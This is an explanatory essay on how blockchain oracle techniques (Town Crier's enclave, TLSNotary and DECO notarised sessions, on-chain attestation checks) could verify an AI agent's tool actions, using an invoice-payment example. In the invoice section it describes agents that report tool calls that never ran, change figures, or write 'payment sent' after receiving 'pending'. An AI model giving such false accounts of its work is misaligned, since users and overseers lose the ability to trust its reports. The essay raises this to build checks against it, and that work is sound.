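# Using blockchain oracles as a model for verifying AI agents' tool actions

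## Smart contracts, oracles and AI agents' tool calls

A blockchain oracle is a service that brings outside information to a program running on a blockchain. These programs, called smart contracts, hold and pay out money under rules set in advance. Many of those rules depend on facts that the blockchain does not contain, such as an exchange rate, an election result or a flight's landing time. Oracle builders have spent about a decade developing ways to show that data came from the website or sensor they name. The same methods now interest people who work with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending email, editing files or paying bills. Users mostly learn what an agent did from the agent's own report, which can be false.

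### Why a smart contract cannot fetch a web page

A blockchain is a public log of transactions that many computers, called nodes, maintain together. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) compares it to a bulletin board where people can add messages but not remove them. The nodes use a consensus protocol to agree on which transactions enter the log and in what order.

Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, the best known of them, can hold programs as well as payments in the log. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page on Ethereum's website, defines a smart contract as code and data stored at an address on the chain, which runs as programmed and isn't controlled by a user. The Ethereum Foundation's *DAOs are not scary, part 1* (2014) repeats the older example of a vending machine from Nick Szabo, who popularized the idea. The machine releases the drink once the buyer inserts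 the right coins, and the buyer needs no judge to enforce the sale.

Every validating node runs a smart contract separately and must reach the same result, so the code has to be deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and input always give the same output. Fetching a web page would break this. *Oracles*, another page on Ethereum's website, gives the example of a contract that looks up the current price of ether, the chain's currency, in dollars. Because the price changes constantly, nodes that checked it at slightly different moments would compute different results and could no longer agree on the state of the chain. Ethereum therefore limits contracts to questions that any node can answer from data already in the log, such as whether an account's owner signed a transaction or whether the account holds enough money to cover it.

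An oracle gets around the restriction by fetching the data once, off the chain. It usually has two parts, a contract and an ordinary server. A contract that needs a price sends a request to the oracle's contract, which records the request in the log. The server watches the log, queries a price API (an address at which software answers requests from other software), extracts the price and sends it back in a transaction. The price is then a fixed entry on the chain, so every node that runs the contract reads the same number. This price is an example of a reading, which is a piece of data that an oracle took from a source at a stated time.

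Beniiche (2020) stresses in *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* that an oracle is the layer that queries a data source and passes on the answer, not the source itself. A contract that uses a price therefore depends on both the exchange that published it and the oracle that delivered it. Beniiche also describes outbound oracles, which send instructions from a contract to the outside world. For example, a contract that has received a rental payment can use one to open a smart lock.

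### The oracle problem

In 2011, the early Bitcoin developer Mike Hearn wrote, "As Bitcoin nodes cannot measure arbitrary conditions, we must rely on an 'oracle'" (quoted in Caldarelli, 2025, *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*). Nodes can check an ordinary payment against the log. When an oracle submits a price, they can check that the right account signed the transaction, but they have nothing to check the price against. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications* (Caldarelli, 2022) calls this a privilege, because oracles put data on the chain without the general agreement that every other entry needs. The oracle problem is that consensus checks transactions but not the data an oracle brings in, so the chain preserves false data just as it preserves true data.

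The failure can begin at the source or in the oracle. The source may be wrong, or someone may have tampered with it, while the oracle works correctly. Or the source may be right and the oracle may garble, withhold or falsify the data. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), financial services built on smart contracts lost more than $400 million in 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022. Such losses can occur even when the oracle transmits the data exactly. If a trader briefly pushes an asset's market price far from its normal level, a contract that uses that price will buy, sell or lend on bad terms.

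Proving where a reading came from does not prove that it is accurate. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that takes New York's weather from one website. An oracle can ensure that the report came from that site but not that it is raining in New York, although a good source's reputation often provides much of the missing assurance. *Oracles* requires an oracle's data to be "correct", but defines this as authenticity (the data came from the right source) and integrity (nobody changed it on the way). A wrong figure that the source itself published would meet both requirements.

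Writers on oracles have disagreed about how much such proofs achieve. Beniiche wrote that the service Provable, formerly Oraclize, "elegantly solves the oracle problem" by sending each reading with an authenticity proof, which is signed evidence that the data came from a particular source and arrived unaltered. Caldarelli, discussing the same service in 2025, argued in effect that proving data arrived unaltered does not prove it was true. Caldarelli is right, but the proof is still worth having because it rules out falsification by the oracle's operator. The source could still have falsified the reading, but the contract's author at least chose that source.

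### Signatures, hashes and enclaves

Authenticity proofs rest on a few tools from cryptography and hardware. The first is the digital signature. The signer computes it from a message with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *Digital Signatures*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists two assurances: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody modified it afterwards. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, which helps anyone who may later need to convince an auditor or a bank. A signature does not show that the message is true. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for example, has signed academic records and put them on the Bitcoin blockchain. A forger can upload a false MIT certificate but cannot sign it as MIT, and an employer who accepts a genuine one still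 relies on MIT to award degrees honestly.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length digest, or hash. With a good hash function, it is infeasible to find two messages with the same hash, according to NIST's *Hash Functions*. A record can therefore contain the hash of a long document instead of the document itself. Anyone who later obtains the document can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the record.

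Whoever holds a signing key can sign anything, so an oracle's operator who has the key can sign an invented price. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is meant to prevent this. It is a program or virtual machine that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. Most phones contain one, and server processors from Intel and AMD now offer them too. An oracle can keep its signing key inside an enclave, where only the oracle's own code can use it. Town Crier, an early research system, did this.

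Someone at a distance still needs to know that the enclave is real and which code is in it. For that the hardware produces an attestation, a statement signed with a key that traces back to the hardware maker. The attestation contains a measurement, the hash of the enclave's initial code and state. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, set out who does what in the exchange:

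- The attester produces the evidence about itself.
- A verifier checks the signature against the maker's endorsement and compares the measurement with a known good value.
- The relying party, which may also be the verifier, uses the result to decide what to do.

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one party makes, from trustworthiness, a quality of the other system. An attestation is information about trustworthiness. Even a valid one establishes only that particular code is running in genuine hardware. Somebody has to read the code to find out whether it does the right thing, and an attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to break the isolation.

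### An agent pays an invoice

Suppose that a small company tells its AI agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $142, and that after a few seconds the agent replies "payment sent". Two pieces of software produced that reply. One is the language model, which generates text. The other is the runtime, an ordinary program that passes text to and from the model and carries out whatever the model asks for. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, describes the division of labour, in which the model never runs anything on its own. Applied to the invoice, it goes like this:

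1. The runtime sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools, with the form that each tool's input must take. One of them makes payments.
2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the payment tool and gives the payee, the amount and the invoice number. The request carries an identifier, which the runtime later uses to match the result to it.
3. The runtime executes the call by sending the details to the payment company's API.
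4. The API returns a response, perhaps a reference number and the word "accepted", and the runtime adds it to the conversation.
5. The model either asks for another call or writes a reply to the user, in this case "payment sent".

Only the third step can move money. The reply in the fifth step is more generated text, and a model can write "payment sent" whether or not the third step took place. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, points out that agents sometimes report calls that never ran. Basu also lists subtler errors: the agent changes a number or a name, presents a guess as a tool result, or says a search found nothing when it found several items. A model that received "pending" and wrote "sent" would be making one of these subtler errors.

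The earlier steps can go wrong too. In step two, the model may enter the wrong payee, and the runtime will then pay a stranger $142 and the reply will be true but incomplete. In step three, the runtime may crash, or its host, the party that controls the machine, may have altered it to falsely report success. The host may be someone other than the user. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and the customer sees only a record of what ran. In step four, "accepted" may mean only that the payment company has queued the instruction.

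Most agent software does little to help the company sort these cases out. *Right to History* (2026) argues that people who delegate work to agents need to know what happened, prove it to others and check that the agent stayed within its permissions. Its survey of existing frameworks found schedulers, approval switches and permission rules, but no lasting record of actions that an outsider could verify.

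### Where the comparison holds and where it does not

A crop-insurance contract pays a farmer when an oracle reports a drought, much as the company's bookkeeper marks an invoice as settled when the agent reports a payment. Both the contract and the bookkeeper are relying parties, which act on an intermediary's report of an event they have no direct access to. The payment company corresponds to the oracle's data source, its response to the reading, and the agent's runtime to the oracle's server.

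Proposals for agents that do business with one another run into the oracle problem. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, imagines one agent hiring another for a computation, with the fee locked in a smart contract that releases it on "a cryptographic proof of completion". Such a proof can exist for a computation, but to confirm that an invoice was paid through a bank, the contract needs a report from outside the chain, which the consensus protocol cannot check.

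The comparison is weaker at one point. A contract's oracle usually reports events that it did not cause: it reads the price of ether and has no part in setting it. An agent reports on its own work. If it misread the invoice, it will probably describe the payment in terms of the same misreading, and if its operator earns a fee for each finished task, the operator gains from a report of success. Repetition is also harder. Several oracles can read the same price, and a doubter can read it again at no cost, but nobody can repeat a payment to test whether it worked without risking paying the supplier twice. (Outbound oracles are the exception. One that has just told a smart lock to open is in much the same position as the agent.)

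One response is to have a separate party, such as a locked-down runtime, an enclave or the payment company, do the reporting instead of the model. That party then acts as an oracle in a broader sense, and the bookkeeper has to decide whether to trust it.

### Three questions about one payment

"Payment sent" can be right or wrong in several ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one point for evidence on another. The call ran if the runtime sent the payment company a request to pay this supplier $142. The response is authentic if the payment company sent the word "accepted" and nobody changed it on the way. The effect occurred if the supplier has the money.

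Almost any combination of answers is possible. The call may run and return an authentic response, but the supplier's bank may reject the transfer the next morning. The host may run the call but substitute a false response. Or the payment may go through but the connection may drop before any response arrives, leaving the agent with no evidence of the payment. If the agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, it may pay the invoice twice.

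Cryptographers can now prove that a particular model produced a particular output, though doing so is slow. Such a proof does not show that the output is true because, as Basu observes, a model can compute a falsehood without any error in the computation. The company could hold a valid proof that the model wrote "payment sent" while the supplier was still waiting for $142.

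## How a trusted-hardware oracle fetches and signs a reading

Town Crier, an oracle that researchers at Cornell University built for Ethereum, keeps its signing key in an enclave. The paper *Town Crier* (Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2016) presents the protocol, a security proof and measurements of a working version. It is detailed enough to follow a single reading from the website to the contract and to see who could interfere with it on the way.

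An ordinary secure web connection does part of the job already. When someone opens a page over HTTPS, the site proves its identity with a certificate, and encryption protects the page in transit. The person who opened the page can be confident of where it came from, but cannot pass that confidence on. Hacking Distributed's *Town Crier* (2017), the post that announced the public launch, gives the example of Carol, who works for a flight insurer and looks up flight WA123 on a flight-tracking site. Carol can tell that the site reported a delay. A contract that receives the report from Carol has only Carol's word for it, because HTTPS does not attach the site's signature to the data. Town Crier gives Carol's job to a program that its operator cannot alter. (Another method, TLSNotary, brings a notary into the connection instead.)

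### The contract, the enclave and the relay

Town Crier has three parts. The Town Crier contract on the blockchain takes requests from other contracts and returns the answers. The enclave, on an ordinary server, fetches web pages and signs what it extracts from them. The enclave uses Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of some Intel processors. The relay, a normal program on the same server, carries messages between the enclave and everything else.

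The relay is necessary because code in an SGX enclave cannot open a network connection by itself and has to go through the operating system, which the host controls. The relay watches the blockchain for new requests, passes them to the enclave, carries the enclave's traffic to and from websites, and posts the answers. Whoever runs the server can rewrite the relay, so Zhang and colleagues designed the protocol assuming the relay may be hostile.

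They did this partly by splitting the HTTPS software in two. The part that checks certificates, agrees on keys and encrypts runs inside the enclave, and only the part that moves packets runs outside. The relay therefore handles only encrypted web traffic. This puts it in the same position as a café's router, and HTTPS already protects users against dishonest routers.

### One request in four messages

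Suppose that a contract has sold a customer ten put options on a company's shares. Each option entitles the customer to the difference if the shares close below an agreed price, here $50. If they close at $42, the contract owes 10 × ($50 − $42) = $80. Zhang and colleagues wrote a contract of this kind, CashSettledPut, to test their system. To settle, it needs the closing price, which takes four messages to arrive:

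1. The options contract sends the Town Crier contract a request, (params, callback). The parameters are a web address, a specification of what to extract from the page, and a time window for fetching it. The callback is the function in the options contract that will receive the answer.
2. The Town Crier contract gives the request a fresh identifier, stores the parameters and puts (id, params) on the chain. The relay picks this up and passes it to the enclave.
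3. The enclave fetches the price and signs (id, params, data), where data is the price. The relay posts the signed answer on the chain.
4. The Town Crier contract checks the answer and calls the callback function with the price. The options contract then pays the customer $80.

Between the second and third messages, the enclave checks that the time window has opened, connects to the web address, and checks that the site's certificate is valid at that moment. It then downloads the page, checks that the window is still open, and extracts the price. If the certificate is invalid or the window has closed, it stops without signing anything. If it can't extract the price, it returns an empty answer so that the contract can handle the failure.

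The enclave checks a website's certificate against a built-in list of certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites' identities. The first version used the same list as Google's Chrome browser. The enclave also needs the correct time, or it might accept an expired certificate. SGX supplies only the time elapsed since a reference point, so the enclave gets its starting time from outside, possibly from the relay. A user can detect a false starting time by requesting a timestamp signed by the enclave and comparing it with another clock.

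The Town Crier contract accepts an answer only if it came from the enclave's account, its identifier belongs to a request that is still open, and its parameters match the stored ones. The parameter check is needed because the enclave does not verify that a request came from the blockchain. To do that, it would have to run Ethereum's client software, whose core is about 50,000 lines of code, more than everything else in the enclave put together. The enclave answers whatever request the relay passes to it and signs the request along with the answer. If the relay changed a request for Friday's closing price into one for Thursday's, the signed answer would contain the Thursday parameters and the contract would reject it.

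The options contract must itself check that each callback came from the Town Crier contract, because otherwise anyone could call the function with an invented price. The sample code in Town Crier's *Getting Started*, a guide for developers, discards callbacks from any other sender.

### How the contract recognises the enclave

None of these steps includes an attestation. At the time, Intel's processors signed attestations with a scheme called EPID, which Ethereum had no built-in way to verify. Writing a verifier as a smart contract would have been error-prone and expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore had each user check the attestation once, off the chain, before relying on the service.

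When the enclave starts, it generates a key pair. The private key stays inside, and the public key goes into the attestation, which ties the key to the code. The key pair also controls an Ethereum account, and the Town Crier contract has that account written into its code. On an ordinary computer, the user checks Intel's signature on the attestation, compares the measurement with the published code, and confirms that the contract contains the attested key.

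After that, any answer from the account must have come from the enclave, as long as the key has not leaked. Ethereum verifies the signature on every transaction, so the contract only has to compare the sender with the account it has stored.

The drawback is that the contract keeps accepting the key whatever happens to the enclave later. If an attacker extracted the key from the chip, Intel could revoke the machine's attestation, and new users would find out when they checked it, but contracts that already relied on the key would continue to pay out on its signatures. Operators would also have to deploy a new contract with a new key each time they updated the enclave's code, because the processor ties the stored key to the old version.

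### Checking attestations on the chain

Contracts can now check attestations themselves, though the direct method is expensive. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, whose price varies. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, checking an attestation in Intel's current format takes about 4 to 5 million gas. The figure for AWS Nitro, Amazon's system of isolated virtual machines, is about 63 million when a contract in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, does the whole check. By comparison, Town Crier's contract used about 35,000 gas to accept an answer and pass it on, not counting the callback function.

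The cost of the Nitro check became a practical obstacle with Fusaka, an Ethereum upgrade that *Measuring the Impact of ENS’s P-256 Precompile Migration* dates to December 3, 2025. Fusaka raised the gas fee for the arithmetic that Nitro's signatures require and limited each transaction to 16,777,216 gas. Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, has adopted the same limit, according to Base's *Execution Engine*. The old check no longer fits in a block on Base, according to *Solidity AWS Nitro Attestation validator*, Base's documentation for a set of verification contracts. Developers have found two ways around this.

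One approach is to have the caller do the hard arithmetic off the chain. The hard step is finding the number inv that gives 1 when multiplied by a number b, modulo a large prime m. Finding inv takes a lot of computation, but checking a proposed value takes one multiplication. The caller submits the values as hints, and the contract rejects any that do not satisfy b × inv ≡ 1 (mod m). A wrong hint can make the check fail but cannot make a forged attestation pass. *Add hinted P-384 Nitro attestation verification for Fusaka* (leanthebean, 2026) measured the cost on a test network. The first check takes five transactions because the contract also has to verify and store Amazon's chain of certificates, and later checks take one.

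The other is a zero-knowledge proof, here a short proof that somebody ran the whole check off the chain and that the attestation passed. Espresso, a blockchain infrastructure company, describes switching to this method for Nitro in *ZK Attestation Verification*. At January 2026 prices, the switch cut the cost of a check from roughly $100 to about 50 cents. Automata, whose contracts verify Intel's format, offers a similar option that produces a proof in two to five minutes, according to its documentation as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Automata DCAP Attestation*.

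| Method | Gas | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intel attestation, checked by the contract | 4–5 million | *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* |
| Intel attestation, zero-knowledge proof | 300,000 | Ecosyste.ms |
| Nitro attestation, checked by the contract before Fusaka | 63 million | Espresso |
| Nitro attestation with hints, first check | 41.3 million over five transactions | leanthebean |
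| Nitro attestation with hints, later checks | 13.8 million | leanthebean |
| Nitro attestation, zero-knowledge proof | 260,000 | Espresso |

Even at the lower prices, it makes sense to check an attestation once per enclave rather than once per reading. Base's sample contract does this by verifying the attestation, comparing the measurement with an approved value, rejecting attestations more than an hour old, and then extracting the enclave's public key for later use. The contract thus enforces for everyone the same link between key and code that Town Crier's users checked themselves. Base's contracts can also reject certificates that Amazon has revoked, but only if a designated operator monitors Amazon's lists and records the revocations on the chain.

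### What the authenticity theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues define authenticity as a limit on what an attacker can achieve. The attacker may run the enclave in any way and then has to produce a public key pk_TC with an attestation att, and a request and data with a signature sig. The system is authentic if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

```
Pr[ VerifySGX(pk_SGX, att, (prog, pk_TC)) = 1
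    and Verify(pk_TC, sig, (id, params, data)) = 1
    and data ≠ prog.Resume(id, params) ]  ≤  negl(λ)
```

The first line requires an attestation, valid under Intel's key pk_SGX, that the published program prog is running and holds the key pk_TC. The second requires a valid signature on the answer under pk_TC. The third requires the data to differ from what prog would have returned for the same request. On the right, λ is the security parameter, which sets the strength of the keys, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ², 1/λ³ and so on as λ grows. In words, nobody has a realistic chance of getting a user to accept an answer that the genuine program would not have given.

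The proof is by contradiction, starting from a package that an attacker has successfully forged. If the public key in the package is the real enclave's, the attacker has forged an ordinary signature, because the enclave never signed that answer. If it is some other key, the attacker has forged an attestation for it. The theorem's assumption that both signature schemes are secure rules out both cases.

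The definition only requires the data to match a program's output, so a wrong closing price still counts as authentic if the website published it. The definition also allows mistakes in the program. Zhang and colleagues wrote their page-scraping code in what they call "an ad hoc manner". If a site rearranged its page and the code picked up the opening price instead of the closing price, the result would still count as authentic.

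An authentic answer can also be ambiguous. In the deployed version of Town Crier, a flight query returns the delay in seconds. According to its documentation, 0 means the flight either was not delayed or has not departed yet. An insurance contract that queried too early would receive an authentic 0 and might reject a claim from a passenger whose flight left six hours late. Zhang and colleagues describe an insurance contract that avoids this by having the enclave wait until several hours after the scheduled departure.

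The theorem also assumes that SGX runs code exactly as written and never leaks a secret. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no proof of this, and that Intel's public documentation did not contain enough information to write one. The theorem is good evidence that a dishonest operator cannot cheat by manipulating messages, but it does not cover an operator who breaks into the chip.

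### What users still have to trust

According to Town Crier's *FAQ*, users still have to trust the hardware, the published code and the website that supplies the data. Trusting the hardware means trusting Intel to have implemented SGX correctly. The *FAQ* argues that Intel could not easily run a fake copy of the service, because the copy would need a new public key and people would notice.

Little of the enclave's code is specific to Town Crier. Of its roughly 46,400 lines, 42,700 are a modified version of mbedTLS, a widely used library for encrypted connections. Zhang and colleagues consider the remaining 3,700 or so few enough for a formal proof of correctness. The contract adds only about 120 lines.

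Trusting the source also means trusting the certificate authorities. If an authority on the enclave's list issued a certificate to an impostor, the enclave could accept the impostor's page as the real site's. The first version did not check for revoked certificates. Zhang and colleagues also tested majority voting among several websites or several enclaves, in case any one of them failed.

Users don't have to trust the relay, because it cannot forge an answer. Tampering with the web traffic breaks the encrypted connection, changing the request causes a parameter mismatch, and changing the answer makes the signature fail. A second theorem shows that an honest user who receives no valid answer can recover the fee, apart from small processing costs.

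The relay can still delay or block an answer, which may suit one of the parties. In the flight-insurance code that Zhang and colleagues published, the customer is paid only when an answer arrives, so an insurer that controlled the server could avoid paying a claim by switching it off. A contract's author can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who gets the money if no answer comes.

A dishonest operator could also exploit control over timing. Zhang and colleagues assume that a source gives the same answer throughout the requested time window. If a price moved during the window, the operator could have the enclave fetch it several times and post the most favourable result, which would still be authentic. A request for last Friday's closing price is safe from this because the figure no longer changes.

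### Checking whether a seller delivered

One of the test applications, SteamTrade, uses the oracle to check whether somebody carried out an action. Steam is an online gaming platform whose users trade games and virtual items. When two strangers exchange an item for ether, whoever goes first risks getting nothing in return. A contract can hold the buyer's ether during the trade, but it cannot check whether the item has changed hands because it has no access to Steam.

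The seller creates a contract with the list of items, the price and a Steam API key that is encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. The buyer makes a trade offer on Steam and pays the price in ether into the contract, with a time limit for the seller to respond. When the time is up, the enclave decrypts the key, retrieves the trades between the two accounts in that period, and looks for one that matches the list exactly. If it finds one, the contract pays the seller. Otherwise, the buyer gets the ether back.

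Zhang and colleagues also describe a simpler version, in which the enclave logs in as the seller and reads from the web page whether the item has been shipped. Juels, one of Town Crier's designers, retells this example in *Town Crier and Chainlink* (2019), where a seller called Alice gives the oracle her password. The operator of an ordinary oracle could read that password on the server and take over her account. Juels argues that other kinds of cryptography cannot solve this, because some machine has to send the real password to Steam.

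SteamTrade differs from an ordinary price feed because its oracle checks for the effect of an action, so a seller would gain nothing by falsely claiming to have sent the item. The company in the earlier example could check its agent's payment the same way. It could have an enclave log in to the company's bank account and look for a transfer of $142 to the supplier, rather than rely on the agent's reply "payment sent". The report would come from a program that had no part in making the payment and had never read the invoice.

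The enclave reads Steam's records at one moment, so if Steam reversed the trade a day later, the contract would already have paid the seller. If the relay blocked the answer, the buyer's ether would stay in the contract, because the published outline of SteamTrade has no step for returning it in that case. The authenticity proof does not cover requests like this one, which use a customer's login and may involve several exchanges with the site.

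Juels mentions a variant in which Alice doesn't hand over her password. She runs an enclave on her own machine, logs in to her account through it, and obtains an attestation that she transferred the game. The buyer can rely on the attestation even though Alice owns the machine, as long as she can't read or change what is inside the enclave. An agent's host would also own the machine if it used its own enclave to report on the agent's actions, so the same condition would apply.

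### Speed and cost

Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on a Dell laptop with SGX. Across 500 runs, the enclave took an average of 180 milliseconds to answer a request for the put option, 505 for flight insurance and 599 for SteamTrade, which needs several exchanges with the website. Fetching and reading the web page took up 87 to 96 percent of that time. Signing took about 20 milliseconds, and passing data into and out of the enclave took about one millisecond. The trusted hardware therefore adds little delay, and the speed of a reading depends mostly on the website.

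The laptop handled 15 to 65 requests per second, depending on the application, with up to 20 enclaves running at once. At the time, all of Ethereum was processing fewer than one transaction per second.

A reading cost between 11.9 and 12.9 cents when ether was worth about $15, and most of that paid for recording the request on the chain. Gas has since become much cheaper in ether, but ether has risen to many times that price. At the January 2026 prices that Espresso used, the same gas would cost about 25 cents. That is trivial for an insurance payout but would add up for an agent that makes thousands of tool calls a day, if each call needed its own blockchain entry.

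### What became of Town Crier

Town Crier opened to the public on Ethereum in 2017 as a free early version with a few query types. Juels describes it as the first public-facing production application to use SGX. In November 2018, Chainlink, a startup that runs a network of oracles, announced it was acquiring the technology. MIT Technology Review's *Blockchain smart contracts can finally have a real world impact* (2018) reported that Chainlink and Town Crier together might be "closer than ever" to solving the oracle problem.

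The researchers' own version is out of date. Its published software images, offered for evaluation, work only with a test network called Rinkeby (bl4ck5un, *Town Crier*). The code last changed in November 2021 (Ecosyste.ms, *Town Crier*).

The Intel service that users needed for their one-time check has also closed. Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* dates the closure to April 2, 2025. Many of the products that relied on the service were no longer serviced by then, and newer ones support only the format that contracts now check for 4 to 5 million gas. Anyone reviving Town Crier would have to rebuild the enclave for that format before a new user could check its key.

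## Notarised web sessions

Town Crier relies on a chip to stop the oracle's operator from inventing a reading, but a notarised web session can do this without special hardware. A second party, the notary, holds part of the encryption key while the client fetches a page, so the client alone cannot make up the website's answer. This produces a web proof, which is evidence that a named server sent particular data over an encrypted web connection. TLSNotary, an open-source protocol from a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation, works this way.

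### Why a saved transcript proves nothing

HTTPS encrypts data using a protocol called TLS. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the server sends its certificate, signs a one-time public key and agrees on secret session keys with the client. Each message they then exchange carries a tag computed from its contents and a session key. The recipient recomputes the tag to check that nobody has altered the message.

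Both ends of the session hold the same keys, so either can compute a valid tag for any message. When a page arrives from the bank with a valid tag, the client knows that the bank sent it, because only the two of them have the keys and the client didn't write it. An outsider can't tell which of them wrote it. A client with $90 in the bank could save the session, change the balance to $9,000, compute a new tag and hand over a transcript in which every tag is correct. The bank's signature would not expose the change, because it covers only the handshake. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) equates such a transcript with a screenshot.

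Adding more cryptography after the session doesn't prevent forgery. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) starts with a simple protocol in which the client records the encrypted session and later proves what it decrypts to. This fails because a client with the session keys can encrypt an invented response and then truthfully prove what that decrypts to.

Websites could solve the problem by signing their data. Allen and colleagues mention a proposed TLS extension that would do this, but every website would have to upgrade. Zhang and colleagues add that a website could then decide which data its users may take elsewhere.

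### Splitting the key

In TLSNotary, the notary joins before the session starts. The client and the notary together play the part of the one client that the server expects. They use secure multi-party computation (MPC), which lets several parties compute a result from secret inputs without showing them to each other. TLSNotary's *Introduction* and TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase* describe the roles. If a company logs in to its bank this way, the session runs roughly as follows:

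1. The client connects to the bank and receives its certificate and one-time public key. The client and the notary jointly compute the session keys, and each ends up with a share. The bank has the complete keys and sees an ordinary connection.
2. The client writes its request, including the login details. Encrypting the request takes both shares, so the two parties do it by MPC, and the notary never sees the text.
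3. The bank's encrypted response reaches the client, which sends the notary a commitment to it. A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The client has had no chance to forge the response, because a valid tag takes both shares.
4. The notary gives up its share, and the client can now read the page and check its tags.
5. The notary signs the commitments and some details of the session. It has not seen the page and does not know which website sent it.
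6. Later, the client shows a relying party the signed record, the bank's certificate and whichever parts of the page it chooses. This is called selective disclosure. The relying party checks the notary's signature, matches the certificate to the one-time key in the record, and matches the disclosed parts to the commitments.

According to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the notary can see only the time of the session, the length of the requests and responses, the number of round trips and the encryption method. (TLSNotary calls the signed record an attestation, but no hardware maker stands behind it.)

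DECO, a related protocol from a team that overlapped with Town Crier's, shows how two parties can share a key that neither of them knows. Let G be a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. The server picks a secret s_S, the notary s_V and the client s_P:

```
server sends    Y_S = s_S·G
notary sends    Y_V = s_V·G              (to the client)
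client sends    Y_P = s_P·G + Y_V        (to the server)

server computes   Z   = s_S·Y_P
client computes   Z_P = s_P·Y_S
notary computes   Z_V = s_V·Y_S          so that  Z_P + Z_V = Z
```

The server follows the standard procedure to compute the shared secret Z, from which it derives the session keys. The client and the notary each hold one of two parts that sum to Z. They use multi-party computation (MPC) to derive shares of the same keys without revealing their parts to each other. This takes a circuit of about 780,000 AND gates, which is one reason the method is slow.

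The order of events matters in DECO, where the notary releases its key share only after the client has handed over the encrypted response. With GCM, a common type of encryption, someone who knows the key can find a second key that decrypts the same data to a different text and still passes the tag check, so DECO also requires the client to commit to its own key share.

### Proving a balance above $142

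Selective disclosure can show an account's balance while hiding its transactions. DECO can also hide the balance by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

Suppose that the supplier in the earlier example will not start work until it knows the company can pay the $142. The company has $2,310 in its account and would rather not say so. The two agree on a query to the bank and on the statement "balance above $142", and the supplier acts as the notary. They run the session as above, up to the point where the company has committed to the encrypted response C and received the missing key share. The company then proves that it knows an encryption key k and a response R for which

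```
Decrypt(k, C) = R ‖ tag
Verify(k_mac, tag, R) = 1
balance in R > 142
```

Here k_mac is the tag key, which both parties know by now, while k and R stay secret. The first two lines mean that C contains a response with a valid tag, and the third is the statement itself. The company also proves that it sent the agreed query, without revealing its password. The supplier learns the bank's name, the length of the messages and that the balance exceeds $142.

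If the balance were $90, the company could not produce the proof. It had to commit to C before it could compute a valid tag, so C must be the ciphertext the bank sent, which decrypts to $90.

A client can still cheat if the proof shows only that a piece of text appears somewhere in the response. Zhang and colleagues describe a customer who sends the bank's help desk a message containing the text `"balance": $5000` and then views that message in the same session. The bank's server did send those characters, so the customer can present them as the account balance. DECO prevents this by having the client also prove that the text sits in the right place in the page's structure. Anyone who accepts partial disclosures needs a check of this kind, because the signatures and tags are valid even when the text is taken out of context.

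Zero-knowledge proofs about encrypted data can be very slow. Proving the contents of one full-sized TLS message directly would take up to 1,027 runs of the AES cipher inside the proof. With CBC-HMAC, a common type of encryption, DECO can reveal a whole message with only three runs. It proves just the encrypted tag, and the notary checks the rest of the message against it. In tests over a wide-area network, the handshake took 2.85 seconds, the query took 2.52 seconds, and the proofs for three sample applications took 3 to 13 seconds.

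DECO's security theorem guarantees that the client cannot lie about what the server sent, the notary cannot feed the client a false response, and the notary learns nothing beyond the agreed statement. The proof assumes standard cryptography and an honest server, so, like Town Crier's, it does not cover cases where the server's own figure is wrong. The statement is also proven only for the time of the session, so the company could borrow $200 in the morning, prove its balance and repay the money in the afternoon.

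Zhang and colleagues expect most applications to use queries that a client can safely repeat. Reading a balance qualifies, but sending a payment usually does not.

### Oraclize's proofs

Oraclize, the oracle service later called Provable, fetched the page itself, so it could have invented the answer, just as the client could in a notarised web session. A contract's author specified a type of source and a query, such as one price field from an exchange's API, and could also request an authenticity proof. According to Beniiche, these proofs could come from an enclave or from an auditable virtual machine, a locked-down computer instance at a cloud provider.

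Beniiche writes that anybody can verify such a proof at any time and that users "don't have to trust Provable". Both points can be true, but users then have to trust the cloud provider or the enclave's maker instead. The advantage is that neither has an obvious interest in the outcome of a particular bet or insurance claim.

### Proxies and "zkTLS"

The joint handshake is resource-intensive because two parties have to do the cryptography together. Proxy designs avoid this by letting the client make a normal TLS connection and hold the complete session keys. The client sends all its traffic through the notary, which forwards and records the encrypted packets.

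According to TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026), the client and notary then check the record. The client proves in zero knowledge that its handshake secret produces the closing handshake messages the notary recorded, which ties the client's keys to this session. It also proves the value the notary needs to recompute the tags on the server's messages. The notary compares the recomputed tags with those it saw in transit. The client cannot substitute an invented response because the notary already has a copy of the real one.

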